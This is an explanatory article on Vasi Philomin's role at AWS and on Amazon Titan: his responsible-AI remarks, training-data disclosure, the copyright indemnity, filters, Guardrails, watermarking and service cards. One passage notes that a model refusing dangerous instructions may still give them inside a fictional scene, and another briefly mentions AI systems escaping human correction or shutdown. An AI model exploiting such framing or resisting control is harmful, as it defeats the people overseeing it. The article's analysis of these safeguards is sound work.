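# Vasi Philomin on the responsible development of Amazon's Titan models

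## Philomin's role at AWS and his views on responsible AI

Vasi Philomin is a computer scientist who was vice president of generative AI at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, until June 2025. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material on request. Philomin oversaw Amazon Titan, the family of text, image and embedding models that AWS announced in April 2023. He also helped create Amazon Bedrock, which gives AWS customers access to Titan and models from other developers. He spoke for these products in the press and at AWS conferences, and one of his subjects was responsible AI, the industry's term for designing and using AI to gain its benefits while limiting its harms. His general views on it take up only two short passages of an interview from November 2023 and a few sentences of another from a year later.

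### Career and departure

Philomin holds a doctorate in computer science and two master's degrees from the University of Maryland, according to the biography in TWIML's *Vasi Philomin*. He specialized in machine learning and computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. He told GeekWire in November 2023 that as a student he spent a summer at the carmaker Daimler-Benz, where he worked on recognizing traffic signs and pedestrians. He then spent more than a decade at Philips, starting as a research scientist and ending in the lighting business. There he introduced City Touch, a system that let cities monitor and control their street lights remotely. City Touch ran on AWS, so Philomin was already an AWS customer when he joined the company.

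Philomin joined AWS around 2017. He ran language and speech services there, such as Lex, for building chatbots, and Polly, for turning text into speech, as well as CodeWhisperer, an assistant for programmers. It is less clear how much of Bedrock and Titan was his own work. CRN's *AWS Loses Generative AI GM And Amazon Bedrock Leader* quotes his LinkedIn profile, where he wrote that he helped build Bedrock "from the ground up". An Amazon spokesman pointed out to Reuters that other AWS vice presidents also worked on generative AI (Bensinger, *Amazon loses an AWS generative AI boss*, 2025). Since both statements can be true, a safeguard in Titan is not, on its own, evidence of a decision by Philomin.

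Philomin left Amazon in June 2025 after eight years. He told Reuters by email that he was leaving for another company but did not name it. Rajesh Sheth, a vice president who had run one of AWS's storage services, took over some of his duties. On June 30, the German industrial group Siemens (2025) announced that Philomin would join as Executive Vice President and Head of Data and Artificial Intelligence on July 1. He reports to Peter Koerte, the chief technology and strategy officer, according to Siemens's press site, and his work includes a foundation model for industry.

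### Foundation models, Bedrock and Titan

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can then adapt to many tasks. For a language model, that data is a massive amount of text, as SiliconANGLE's *AWS doubles down on generative AI training* (2023) explained on the day AWS announced Bedrock and Titan. The developer does the expensive part of the work once. A company that wants a tool for summarizing contracts can then start from the finished model and either give it instructions or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular use.

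Most companies don't want to run such models on their own machines, and Bedrock is meant for them. Amazon describes it as a managed service, in which AWS operates the models and the customer's software sends requests to them through a single programming interface. When GeekWire interviewed Philomin, Bedrock offered models from AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Stability AI and Amazon itself.

Titan was Amazon's own contribution to that catalog. AWS trained the models in-house, according to a TechCrunch report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. The family includes text models, an image generator and embedding models, which convert a passage or picture into a list of numbers so that software can search for others with a similar meaning. AWS describes Titan as a suite for "a range of applications", a deliberately vague description because customers choose the applications.

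The customers are mostly software developers. Philomin described Bedrock to VentureBeat in April 2024 as a place where people come to build applications. The Verge, in an article that AIPressRoom reposted, contrasted the Titan image generator with consumer products such as OpenAI's DALL-E. Members of the public will usually read Titan's text inside another company's product, and may well not learn that Titan produced it. AWS and the developer therefore have different responsibilities. AWS can choose the training data, test the model and publish its limits, while the developer decides what the model is for, what instructions it receives and whether a person looks at the result before it reaches anybody.

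Philomin gave only commercial reasons for AWS building Bedrock. He told GeekWire that AWS had asked customers what troubled them about generative AI and heard three concerns: no one model suits every purpose, companies need a way to differ from rivals who can buy the same AI, and some uses cost more than they are worth. None of these was about harm to anyone. They explain what he stressed in most of his public appearances, including one for Techstrong AI where he presented the later Nova models in terms of price and performance.

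### Responsible AI and regulation

When GeekWire asked Philomin about regulation, he described what Amazon was doing voluntarily. He said the company had a responsible AI framework covering "issues like fairness, explainability, robustness and governance", but he did not define the four terms. For AWS, fairness concerns how a system affects different groups of users, and AWS's *Responsible AI* describes explainability as understanding and evaluating a system's outputs. Robustness ordinarily means that a system keeps working when its inputs are odd or hostile, and governance means the rules and duties an organization uses to ensure all this. For example, a tool that ranks job applicants is unfair if it marks down women for no good reason, and it lacks explainability if no recruiter can find out why it ranked one person above another. It is not robust if a misspelled job title can disrupt its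 rankings, and governance has failed if nobody at the firm is responsible for looking for such faults.

In addition to the framework, Philomin asked for enough education about AI and machine learning, and for organizations to be open about their AI systems "so individuals can make informed choices about their use of AI tools". The second aim is good, but it is harder than it sounds for a company in AWS's position because what AWS publishes about Titan goes first to developers. People who use the developers' products can make an informed choice only if the developers pass that information on, and Philomin did not say how AWS would ensure that they do.

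It is unclear how far these were his personal views. He spoke as "we", and both his phrase "people-centric approach" and his emphasis on education also appear on AWS's page on building AI responsibly. The interview is good evidence of the position Philomin was willing to defend in public, but much weaker evidence of his own priorities. It also doesn't cover how AWS measures fairness, what result would be bad enough to hold a model back, or who would make that decision, which are the things an outsider would most want to know about such a framework.

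Philomin introduced the four terms with "issues like", so they are examples. AWS's *Responsible AI* also lists privacy and security, safety (by which AWS means reducing harmful output and misuse) and controllability, and AWS revises the list as the technology changes. Philomin's omission of safety in 2023 does not show that he or AWS thought it unimportant.

Philomin addressed regulation directly a year later, in a group briefing at AWS's annual conference, re:Invent 2024, which TechRadar reported in *Does generative AI replace people?*. He said regulation was "absolutely needed", but that it would stifle innovation if every country made its own rules with nothing in common. He added that AWS was working with regulators to get them to talk to each other. This is a more definite position than the one he took in GeekWire, but it concerns consistency between countries' rules, and he named no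 practice that he wanted the law to forbid or require. A cloud company that sells the same service in dozens of countries has an obvious interest in uniform rules, whether they are strict or lax.

Philomin told the journalists that the challenges of responsible AI were not difficult to overcome and that the industry just needed time. Amazon had been a little more guarded in its statement on responsible generative AI, where it listed accuracy, fairness, intellectual property, appropriate use, toxicity and privacy as concerns and conceded that it did not have all the answers. The only argument TechRadar reports from Philomin for his optimism is that a great deal of research was going on.

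### Human checking, agents and jobs

Philomin's most practical advice was that people should keep checking what AI produces. "You definitely want humans to continue to verify AI processes," he told GeekWire. The show notes for *Laying the Bedrock for Gen-AI at Amazon with Vasi Philomin*, the Shift AI podcast from which GeekWire took its text, describe human oversight as "still essential". The advice is sound, since language models can write fluent sentences that are false, but Philomin did not say who should do the checking or how much of the output they should check. Checking a summary of a contract, for example, requires reading the contract, so the summary saves little time. More thorough checking therefore reduces the productivity gain he promised in the same interview.

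Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, make the difficulty greater. Philomin was enthusiastic about them, and in the TechRadar briefing he called an agent "a digital worker" that "automates work, not just chats with you". He looked forward to a supervisor agent that would direct several specialized ones, and to companies trying out different organization charts made up of agents. A person can read a draft before sending it, but if an agent orders a replacement for a customer's lost parcel, a person can check the order only afterwards, unless the developer has made the agent wait for approval. In Philomin's scheme the supervisor is also software, and the article includes no remark from him on where the human checker of 2023 would now fit. He did mention guardrails, meaning company-wide rules on what an application may discuss, but these restrict topics and don't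 require a person to review an agent's actions.

Describing agents as workers raises the question of human jobs, which Philomin addressed himself: "Does generative AI replace people? I strongly don't believe so." He argued that AI takes over the dull parts of a job and leaves people the parts they like. Software developers, for example, would hand routine code to a machine. He said that in Amazon's warehouses, Kiva robots had taken over lifting heavy shelves, the workers had moved to other tasks, and Amazon had recruited more people overall. He said people would compete against other people who use AI, rather than against AI itself, and that anyone who refused to use it would be at a disadvantage, like someone who refuses to own a smartphone.

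The warehouse example is Philomin's best evidence, but it shows only that automation and hiring can rise together, not that they must. Amazon presumably needed more people because it was shipping more goods, and a firm whose output stays level has no such reason to hire. His point about competing with other humans is not very reassuring either. If one programmer with an assistant can do the work of two, an employer may keep only one, and the other still loses a job. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was less optimistic in June 2025, the month Philomin left. In a memo that Bensinger describes, Jassy expected the company's success with AI to lead to fewer corporate jobs, with fewer people doing some of today's work and more people doing other kinds. The growth in other kinds of work is close to what Philomin had said. The fall in corporate jobs is hard to reconcile with the impression he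 gave, though he had denied only that AI replaces people and had not forecast Amazon's headcount.

### Catastrophic risk

All of this concerns AI in ordinary business use: whether the output is reliable, whether customers know what they are buying, and what happens to the staff. A separate debate concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, or people losing the ability to correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. Philomin mentions neither in GeekWire or TechRadar.

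There is also no sign of responsible AI in Philomin's interview with Craig Smith, a former *New York Times* journalist, which Eye on A.I. (2023) released as a podcast on December 29. Judging by their titles, its eight chapters cover his background, Amazon's strategy, the choice of models and agents, with agents taking up more than fourteen of some thirty-seven minutes. None of the titles refers to risk or safety, though they are only a rough guide to the conversation. An unsigned summary of the episode, *#162 Vasi Philomin* (2023), includes his prediction that people and AI will collaborate. The closest it comes to responsible AI is a mention of privacy and security for customers who adapt a model to their needs. The summary is a weak source, as it gives his title as vice president of "General Dev AI", apparently a machine transcription error for "generative AI".

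Philomin's silence about the end of human control is not evidence that he dismisses the danger or that he worries about it. The subject was unlikely to come up on a podcast about the changing workplace or in a briefing at a sales conference, and he could have given the same interviews while holding either view.

Robustness, governance and human checking would also help against the larger dangers, up to a point. But checking works only while the checker can tell a bad output from a good one and has the power to stop it, and loss of control means that one of those conditions no longer holds. Philomin's advice to keep people checking was about the quality of work, and he said nothing to extend it to those dangers.

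### Who else spoke for Titan

Several other people spoke publicly for Amazon about Titan and responsible AI, and their statements are easy to misattribute to Philomin. The most prominent was Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president who presented the Titan image generator on stage in November 2023. Philomin told The Verge that the generator's invisible watermark, a hidden signal that identifies an image as Titan's, was part of a voluntary commitment Amazon had made at the White House. Sivasubramanian made the same connection on stage, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *Amazon Finally Releases Its Own AI-Powered Image Generator*. Sivasubramanian, rather than Philomin, promised to protect customers against copyright claims over Titan's images. ETCentric's *Amazon Previews Titan Image Generator for Bedrock Clients* distinguishes between the two speakers.

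Bratin Saha, another AWS vice president, vouched for the accuracy of the Titan models when Amazon announced them, according to TechStory's *Amazon's Bedrock cloud service to offer AI-generated text for developers*. Diya Wynn, who led the responsible AI practice that works with AWS's customers, explained that work in Tech Brew's *How AWS helps companies manage AI responsibly* (2023).

Peter Hallinan, who led AWS's work on the science and practice of responsible AI, was the technical specialist. He wrote the company's fuller statement of its position, *Amazon Web Services Reaffirms its Commitment to Responsible Generative AI*, under his own name. Philomin did not write Amazon's essay "Generative AI is the future" or its essay from the 2024 SXSW festival.

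## Titan's training data and the copyright protection offered to customers

AWS has told customers what kinds of data it used to train Titan, but not which datasets. It has also promised to pay if somebody sues a customer over what Titan produces. Because customers cannot inspect the data, they have to rely on this promise.

Philomin seems to have said very little about Titan's training data or the copyright protection offered to customers. The one text on these subjects that carries his name is *Announcing new tools and capabilities to enable responsible AI innovation*, an AWS blog post he signed with Peter Hallinan at the end of November 2023. They wrote that AWS had considered responsible AI at every stage of building the image generator, "including training data selection", but did not say what data it had selected. They explained the copyright protection, an indemnity, at more length.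 Philomin endorsed the post by signing it, but it is hard to know how much of it he wrote. There is no known interview in which he discusses either subject.

### Where the data came from

Amazon gave its fullest account of Titan's training data in October 2023, when the UK government asked AI companies about their practices ahead of its summit on AI safety. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists three sources: data licensed from third parties, open-source datasets, and "publicly-available data where appropriate". Licensed data comes with the agreement of whoever sold the license. Anyone may download an open-source dataset and use it on published terms, though the people who compiled it don't necessarily own everything in it. "Publicly available" is the loosest description, because it can include material whose owners haven't agreed to its use. For example, a photograph on a newspaper's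 website is publicly available, but the newspaper or the photographer still owns the copyright.

Before adding a dataset, AWS reviewed it for "possible bias, toxicity, legal, and other quality considerations". Amazon did not explain what would lead a reviewer to reject a dataset, or say whether its reviewers had ever rejected one. The legal review is especially hard to interpret, because it could mean that AWS checked that the rights holders had agreed to the use, or only that Amazon's lawyers thought they could defend it in court.

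Amazon also treats the training data as confidential. It encrypts the data, restricts access and deletes what it no longer needs. Restricting access helps prevent attackers from corrupting the model by altering its training data. Because Amazon also keeps the contents secret, nobody outside the company can check the review.

The list of three sources was not quite complete, because Amazon said in the same statement that it also trained and tested Titan's text models with synthetic data, meaning data it had made itself. For instance, it gave the models prompts that referred to different races, religions, genders and political ideologies, and measured the responses for bias.

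AWS at first disclosed much less about the image generator's training data. When it announced the model in November 2023, it told TechCrunch only that it had used a "diverse set of datasets". According to the TechCrunch report that Slashdot quoted, the company declined to name the datasets' sources or say whether it had permission from the images' creators or was paying them. When AWS released the second version nine months later, TechCrunch's *Amazon upgrades its AI image generator* still described the company as vague, reporting that it had said only that the data combined proprietary and licensed material. TechCrunch suggested that developers across the industry keep such details secret because they regard training data as a competitive advantage and because disclosure can lead to lawsuits. PetaPixel's *Amazon Releases Second Version of its AI Image Generator With More Controls* (2024)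 also pointed to the risk of lawsuits, and called the use of copyrighted work in training an open legal question.

AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2025), a service card describing the model's design and limits as of December 2024, lists open-source datasets and, again, publicly available data "where appropriate", in addition to proprietary and licensed data. This fuller list is less reassuring than "proprietary and licensed" alone, which sounds as though Amazon owned or had paid for everything.

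According to the card, AWS removed duplicate pairs of images and captions, low-quality images, and images that violated its internal design policies. Removing duplicates matters for copyright because a model trained many times on the same picture is more likely to reproduce it. AWS makes this point in its *Generative AI Development Disclosure*, a page about all its generative AI services that was online in April 2026, and also acknowledges there that its data may include material crawled from the web and "rights-protected material". Because the page covers every service, it does not prove that Titan in particular learned from copyrighted work, but it would be unwise to assume that Titan did not.

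AWS is clearer about personal information. *Amazon Model Training & Privacy* says that the training data generally contains such information only incidentally, and that AWS does not try to identify anyone from it. For people in the EU and the UK, AWS relies on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that does not require their consent. Anyone who finds their own details in a model's output can ask AWS to remove or correct them. The page describes this procedure for personal information only, so an illustrator could not use it to have her drawings removed.

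### Two claims about harmful content

AWS has made a second claim about data, which is easy to confuse with the review. On April 13, 2023, *AWS Announces New Tools for Building with Generative AI* (Sivasubramanian, 2023) introduced the Titan models. In the full post, AWS described them as "built to detect and remove harmful content in the data". Most readers would take "the data" to mean Titan's training data. In July, a week after signing the White House commitments, Amazon repeated the sentence but specified that this was the data "that customers provide for customization".

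Those words change the claim a good deal, because customization here means fine-tuning. A customer supplies labeled examples, perhaps as few as 20, and Bedrock trains a private copy of the model on them. AWS says that nobody else can use that copy and that none of the examples are used to train the original model. If a bank fine-tuned Titan on old customer-service chats, some of them abusive, then under the July wording the system should remove the abusive messages before training the bank's copy. That would be useful to the bank, but it has no bearing on the text used to train the original Titan.

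The July version also makes better literal sense, since a finished model, or the service around it, can screen what a customer uploads, but no model can clean its own training data before it is trained. AWS did not adopt the narrower wording everywhere, however, and its user guide for the image model, *Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 model*, still had the April sentence in August 2026.

Amazon said in its October statement that it screened out data that could make its models less reliable or less safe, and the image generator's card describes filtering of the original training images. Both are better evidence than the April sentence of what AWS did with its own data. Neither kind of filtering checks for copyright, however, and a filter for hate speech and violence will let through a harmless photograph used without permission.

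### The transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose. In its May 2024 edition, Titan Text Express, an Amazon text model, scored zero on all ten indicators about data. These included whether Amazon disclosed the sources of the data, how it curated the data, how it filtered out harmful material, and the copyright status of the remaining data.

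The score for filtering was zero because the index requires a description of the filter. AWS had said repeatedly that it removed harmful content, but it had not explained what it counted as harmful, how the filter worked or how much it removed. Readers therefore had almost nothing they could check or compare with another developer's practice. The July wording makes AWS's claim even weaker evidence about the original training data.

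The model scored 41 out of 100 in 2024, with no points from those ten data indicators. Amazon's Titan Text had scored 12 in October 2023, when it was still in limited preview. AWS then released the text models and published a service card for them, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

AWS could have carried out the review and used data lawfully and still scored zero, because a developer can choose its data carefully without telling anyone. But AWS was much less open about the data for the model Philomin oversaw than he had called for in GeekWire.

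### What the indemnity covers

Section 50.10 of the AWS Service Terms, which apply to all AWS customers, contains an indemnity. In the version of May 11, 2026, AWS promises to defend a customer against any third-party claim that the output of a listed model infringes the third party's intellectual property rights, and to pay the final judgment or settlement. The indemnity also covers the customer's employees, officers and directors.

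The list includes the Titan text models (Lite, Express and Premier), the embedding models and the image generator. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, the Titan text models were still on it in August 2026. The list excludes other developers' models, even when customers use them through Bedrock.

AWS does not cap what it will pay under the indemnity. This is a concession, because the general AWS Customer Agreement normally limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service in the preceding twelve months. A small shop might spend a few hundred dollars a year on images, and a cap at that level would make the indemnity almost worthless.

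Amazon's copyright protection covers only "generally available" features, which explains a discrepancy from the launch. Sivasubramanian promised on stage that the protection would extend to the image generator, and The Verge, in the article that AIPressRoom reposted, also reported that it included text-to-image. But the post by Philomin and Hallinan doesn't list the image generator among the protected services, because it was still in preview. The protection they described would therefore have applied to the text and embedding models first, and a company that published an image made with the preview could not safely have relied on it.

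To use the indemnity, a customer must give AWS prompt written notice of the claim, let AWS control the defense, and cooperate at AWS's expense. AWS can choose the settlement terms but needs the customer's written consent, which the customer may not unreasonably withhold. The customer must also have kept enough records to show that it qualifies. According to the AWS service card, Bedrock does not store prompts or images, although customers can save them in their own storage. A customer that never saved them may be unable to show how it made the disputed image.

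AWS owes the customer nothing if any of the following is true:

- The customer's own input infringes somebody's rights, and the claim arises from output made with it.
- The customer interferes with the filters, fails to turn on those available, or disregards AWS's instructions.
- The customer's use of the model breaches its agreement with AWS.
- The customer has fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model, and the infringement would not have happened without that change.
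- The claim arises after the customer has received notice to stop using the output.
- The customer knows, or reasonably should know, that the output may infringe.
- The claim is about a trademark or related rights.

Some of these exclusions are broader than they first appear. In the same terms, AWS forbids customers to remove watermarks, so a customer who removes one is in breach and may lose the protection. The trademark exclusion matters most to advertisers, whose images often show products and packaging.

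AWS has a separate, older indemnity for claims against the service itself. Philomin and Hallinan explained that it also covers claims over the data used to train the models. If an artist sued a customer claiming that Titan was trained on her work without permission, rather than that a particular picture resembled hers, the customer would rely on this indemnity. Under the AWS Customer Agreement, AWS would have to obtain the rights, replace or change the part of the service at issue, or withdraw it.

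Their own, simpler summary of the output indemnity was that customers "who use the services responsibly" are protected, and that AWS will defend them if they are sued. This is accurate, but it reduces nearly all of the exclusions to the word "responsibly". A retailer could act responsibly and still lose a trademark case without any help from AWS.

### A retailer's advertisement

Suppose an employee at a chain of camping shops asks an image generator for a picture of a red tent beside a mountain lake at dawn, and the chain uses the result in its spring advertisements. A photographer sues because the picture is nearly identical to one she took years earlier, which nobody at the chain had seen. The chain used the released version of the generator, did not change its filters, and saved both the prompt and the picture.

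AWS wrote the indemnity for cases like this. The shop notifies AWS in writing and hands over its records, and AWS appoints the lawyers. If they settle with the photographer for $80,000 and the shop consents, AWS pays. The shop should take the picture down as soon as it receives notice to stop, because AWS will not cover claims that arise after the notice.

The outcome would be different if the employee had found the photographer's picture online and uploaded it as a reference image so that Titan would copy the layout. The input would very probably infringe her rights, and the shop should have known that the result might too, so AWS could refuse to defend the shop. The shop might even be worse off than if it had no indemnity. The AWS Customer Agreement requires customers to defend AWS against claims that their own content infringes, so if the photographer also sued AWS, the shop could have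 to pay for both defenses.

The protection is harder to apply when a customer has fine-tuned the model. Suppose the shop had trained its private copy on its own photographs of its tents, and the copy then produced the lake from the photographer's picture. AWS can refuse to pay only if the infringement would not have occurred without the fine-tuning. Knowing whether her photograph was in Titan's original training data would help settle that, but AWS keeps this information confidential, so the shop would be in a weak position in a dispute.

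### Who benefits

A customer with an indemnity can still be sued. It would have to find its records, answer questions and perhaps abandon an advertising campaign, and AWS promises to cover a judgment or settlement but not lost sales. Artists have a more serious complaint, because an indemnity gives them no payment, no credit and no way to refuse. By the time AWS announced its image generator, artists had criticized and even sued other companies for training on their work without permission, as Gizmodo noted in its report on the launch. TechCrunch wrote that AWS offers the indemnity "in lieu of transparency". This is a poor exchange for artists. The indemnity does mean that an artist who wins against a small shop can collect the money, but she will have to beat Amazon's lawyers first.

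The case for the protection is that AWS knows more about Titan's training data than its customers do and can do more to reduce the copyright risk. The camping shop cannot examine the data, and it would be unreasonable to expect it to search the world's photographs for a match. AWS chose the data and can remove duplicates, buy licenses or tighten the filters. Because the protection has no cap, AWS also has some financial reason to do so. As an arrangement between AWS and its customers, this seems right to me, and fairer than leaving the risk with the shop.

 

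The incentive is limited, however, because it works only when somebody sues. An artist who does not know that her work was in the training data has less reason to look for copies of it, and less evidence if she finds one. If Titan was trained on her pictures but never closely reproduced any of them, AWS will not have to pay anything for her work under the output indemnity. Publishing the sources would help her in both situations, and AWS could do so while keeping the indemnity.

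## How Titan blocked harmful content, marked its images and was documented

To prevent harmful output, AWS selected Titan's training data, trained the models to behave as it wanted, and filtered both their inputs and their outputs. It also sold customers additional filters, watermarked every generated image, and published some test results. Philomin spoke publicly about the additional filters and the watermark. Most of what outsiders know about the built-in protections comes from AWS's service cards, which are unsigned.

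### A request's path through Titan

AWS's service card *Amazon Titan Text Premier* (2025) describes how the most capable of the Titan text models answers a question, or prompt. Suppose someone asks a bank's help chatbot, built on this model, how to replace a lost card. A filter first checks the prompt against AWS's safety and fairness rules. If the bank has asked for retrieval, Titan then adds relevant material to the prompt, such as the bank's page on lost cards. The model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token, a piece of text about six characters long. A second filter checks the answer before Titan returns it to the chatbot.

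In this order, the first filter runs before Titan adds the retrieved material. If the bank's document store contained something abusive, only the model and the second filter could keep it from reaching the reader.

If somebody asks the chatbot how to build a bomb, either filter can block the exchange, but the model should also refuse on its own because AWS trained it to. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer shows the model prompts paired with good answers, which can include polite refusals, and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Both methods change the model itself so that it tends to refuse such requests. A filter is a separate check that blocks a prompt or an answer regardless of what the model would have done, and AWS can adjust it without retraining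 the model.

Both the model and the filter can let harmful content through. A model that refuses a plain request for dangerous instructions may still supply them in a scene for a novel if its training examples contained nothing similar. A filter can miss an insult that uses no offensive words. Both can also reject harmless requests. The model might decline to tell a parent which household chemicals are poisonous, and a profanity filter might block a customer's complaint that quotes a cashier's swearing.

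AWS acknowledges that a model trained too hard to be harmless becomes less helpful, so it measured both harmful responses and wrongful refusals. On its own set of harmless and hostile prompts, 0.68% of Titan Text Premier's responses were harmful, and the model wrongly declined to give a direct answer to 2.1% of the harmless prompts. AWS didn't specify whether the 0.68% was a share of all the prompts or only the hostile ones. If it was a share of all the prompts, and only half of those were hostile, the rate on the hostile ones could be as high as 1.36%. AWS also didn't specify whether the filters were on during the test, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the result is due to training and how much to filtering.

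AWS intended the safety features for English only, although it trained the model on text in many languages and the model will translate if asked. A bank with Spanish-speaking customers would therefore have to test the protections itself, and test them again after fine-tuning, since further training can weaken what the model learned about refusing. AWS's fine-tuning method is meant to keep such changes small, but AWS still tells customers to retest.

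The image generator also filters both its inputs and its outputs, and customers cannot configure the filters or turn them off. A blocked request produces an error message instead of a picture. The first version was too strict. In AWS's tests on harmless prompts, it accepted 86.5% of 100,000 captions of ordinary photographs and only 76.7% of a list of common nouns and short phrases. AWS added training data for the second version and raised both figures to about 91.5%, though that version still refused more than 8,000 of the captions. It blocked 90% of a separate set of prompts that asked for violence, nudity, abuse and the like.

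### Guardrails and the 85% figure

The built-in filters enforce AWS's rules, but a customer may want others. For example, a bank might not want its chatbot to recommend shares, even though the subject is harmless. Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock, which AWS previewed in November 2023 and released in April 2024, lets customers set such rules for any text model on Bedrock, including fine-tuned ones. It checks what the customer's application sends to the model and what the model sends back.

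Philomin presented Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock to the analyst Zeus Kerravala in a briefing before the April release. He said that other providers usually offered either safety or privacy protections, and that "we're bringing the two together," according to SiliconANGLE's *New Amazon Bedrock offerings provide a new way to fast-track generative AI* (2024). For safety, a customer describes forbidden topics in ordinary language and sets how strictly the tool filters hate speech, insults and other unwanted content. For privacy, the tool can block or mask personal details. In a demonstration in AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock now available with new safety filters*, it masked a caller's name, email address and booking number in a summary of a phone call about a hotel. Customers can also block up to 10,000 words or short phrases, including competitors' names, so the tool serves commercial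 purposes as well as safety.

In July 2024 AWS made Guardrails available for models outside Bedrock. Philomin told VentureBeat that it helped with "safety, privacy and truthfulness" and that customers could apply it even to OpenAI's models. Truthfulness referred to a new check on whether an answer agrees with the customer's own data, which AWS said could catch more than 75% of hallucinations, or made-up statements. If the bank's page on lost cards gave an old telephone number, an answer that repeated it would pass the check. VentureBeat's *AWS makes Guardrails a standalone API as it updates Bedrock* noted that competing services such as Microsoft's Azure AI had similar features, so Philomin's claim in April that no other cloud provider offered such a tool was true, at best, only of the combination of features. In March 2025 AWS extended the content filters to images, as it announced in *Amazon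 Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters*.

The best-known claim about Guardrails is that it blocks "up to 85%" of harmful content. SiliconANGLE printed the figure in Kerravala's words, not Philomin's. In its press release of April 23, 2024, Amazon said that Guardrails added to the models' own protection and helped customers "block up to 85% of harmful content". In its blog post, AWS instead said it could block "as much as 85% more harmful content" than the protection built into some models on Bedrock.

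The natural reading of the press release is that Guardrails blocks up to 85% of the harmful outputs that the model's own protection misses. If 100 get past the model, at least 15 remain. The blog post instead describes blocking 85% more harmful outputs than the model's own protection does. If that protection stops 40 out of 100, blocking 85% more means blocking 74, which leaves 26. If Guardrails had caught 85% of the 60 that got past the model, only 9 would be left. A customer deciding whether a person must review the chatbot's answers would want to know which of these AWS meant.

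AWS did not disclose enough in either announcement to settle it. It did not name the models or the test set, define harmful content, or say how strictly it had set the filters. "Up to" also makes 85% the best result, so a customer could get a much worse one without contradicting AWS. The most serious omission is the number of harmless messages that Guardrails blocked in the same test. The 85% means little without that number, because a filter that blocked everything would stop all harmful content but be useless. The figure also may not apply to Titan, because AWS referred only to "some" models.

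### The image watermark

Titan's watermark was meant for misuse that filters do much less to prevent, such as passing off a realistic picture of a flooded street as news. Philomin told The Verge in November 2023, in the article that AIPressRoom reposted, that AWS wanted to mark an image as made with AI, and by Titan in particular, without altering how it looked or slowing its creation. AWS also wanted a mark that "cannot be cropped or compressed out". Philomin added that the watermark was not confined to the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside a picture, which is easily lost when someone copies or converts the file.

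Philomin cited the White House commitments that Amazon made that July. In its own list of them, Amazon promised mechanisms that "enable users to determine" whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, through watermarks, records of origin or both. The version in ETO AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* has a stronger aim, to "ensure that users know". An invisible watermark with a detection tool can meet the first standard but not, by itself, the second, because a person who sees an image will not know it is AI-generated unless somebody checks it and tells them.

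AWS left it to developers to label Titan's images for their users. Philomin said this was by design, since Titan is a model and not a finished product, and the developers who build on it choose how to inform their users. This is partly reasonable, because AWS doesn't control the screen on which the picture appears, and a label that suits a stock-photo site might not suit a tool for furniture designers. But developers who want to pass off Titan's pictures as photographs have the least reason to label them. Gizmodo's *Amazon’s New AI Image Generator Creates an ‘Invisible Watermark’ on Every Deepfake* criticized such watermarking schemes for leaving the work to individual users, who would also face a different system from every company.

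During the preview, only AWS could verify an image's origin, an Amazon spokesperson told Gizmodo. In April 2024, AWS released a tool that lets customers upload an image and reports whether it found the watermark and with how much confidence. AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator and watermark detection API are now available* shows the tool recognizing an image of an iguana that Titan had generated. The tool returned "not generated" for an image of a meerkat from Stable Diffusion, another company's AI model. That result is correct because the tool looks only for Titan's watermark, but it does not mean that the meerkat image is a real photograph.

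AWS was more cautious than Philomin about how durable the mark is. In the same post, it called the watermarks "designed to be tamper-resistant" but warned that detection confidence might be low if somebody had modified the image. The user guide online in August 2026 still had a similar warning, and AWS still offered detection only as a preview in two of its US regions. Philomin's "cannot" is a stronger claim than AWS's documents support, and AWS published no test results with it. The warnings don't prove that cropping or compression removes the mark, however, since there are many other ways to modify an image. In a statement to the security company HiddenLayer, AWS confirmed an issue with the watermarking feature, and it released a fix on September 13, 2024.

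A week after that, AWS began adding a second kind of mark, called Content Credentials. These are metadata in a format maintained by an industry coalition, and they record the model, the platform and the type of task, according to AWS's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024). Anyone can read them on a public website, without using Bedrock. However, people can remove metadata, which is the weakness Philomin had wanted to avoid. The two marks therefore complement each other fairly well, since the watermark may remain after someone removes the more easily read credentials.

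### The Service Cards

The card for Titan Text Premier applies to the model as of May 7, 2024, although the sentence that gives this date names the image generator by mistake. AWS lists uses such as writing, summarizing, answering questions and conversation. In its worked example, an online shop uses the model to turn a list of features into a short description of trash bags. AWS also says the model is not designed to give opinions or medical, legal or financial advice, so the bank from earlier would have to limit its chatbot to matters like lost bank cards.

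AWS admits that the model can make factual errors. For example, it might count eight whole numbers that are both bigger than -1 and smaller than -10, when there are none, or write a biography of a Swedish artist whose name AWS had invented. The model gives no confidence score with its answers, and AWS tells customers to include human review, where appropriate, when a decision affects a person's rights or access to essential services. Philomin had given much the same advice in GeekWire, but the card is more specific about when it applies.

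The main results, apart from the test of harmful responses and refusals, were these:

| Test of Titan Text Premier | Result |
|---|---|
| BoolQ, about 16,000 yes-or-no questions on general knowledge | 90% correct |
| Questions with retrieved documents to draw on | 85% correct, 94% faithful to the documents, 89% citation accuracy |
| Questions and film reviews with small changes of wording | 0.80 and 0.96 out of 1 |
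| 176 complex conversations needing up to 10 actions | 84% successful |
| CivilComments, online comments that people had sorted by type of toxicity | 72% accuracy |
| BBQ, questions that invite stereotypes about nine attributes, such as race and age | 91% correct, bias score of 4.6% on ambiguous questions |

Some of these results are less impressive than they look. Random guessing would get about half of a set of yes-or-no questions right. With retrieval, which AWS recommends to customers who need accurate information, 15% of answers were still wrong. The bias score runs from -100% to 100%, with zero as neutral, so 4.6% is a slight lean towards the stereotypes. But AWS gives one figure for all nine attributes, so a lean towards stereotypes about age could cancel out a lean against those about religion.

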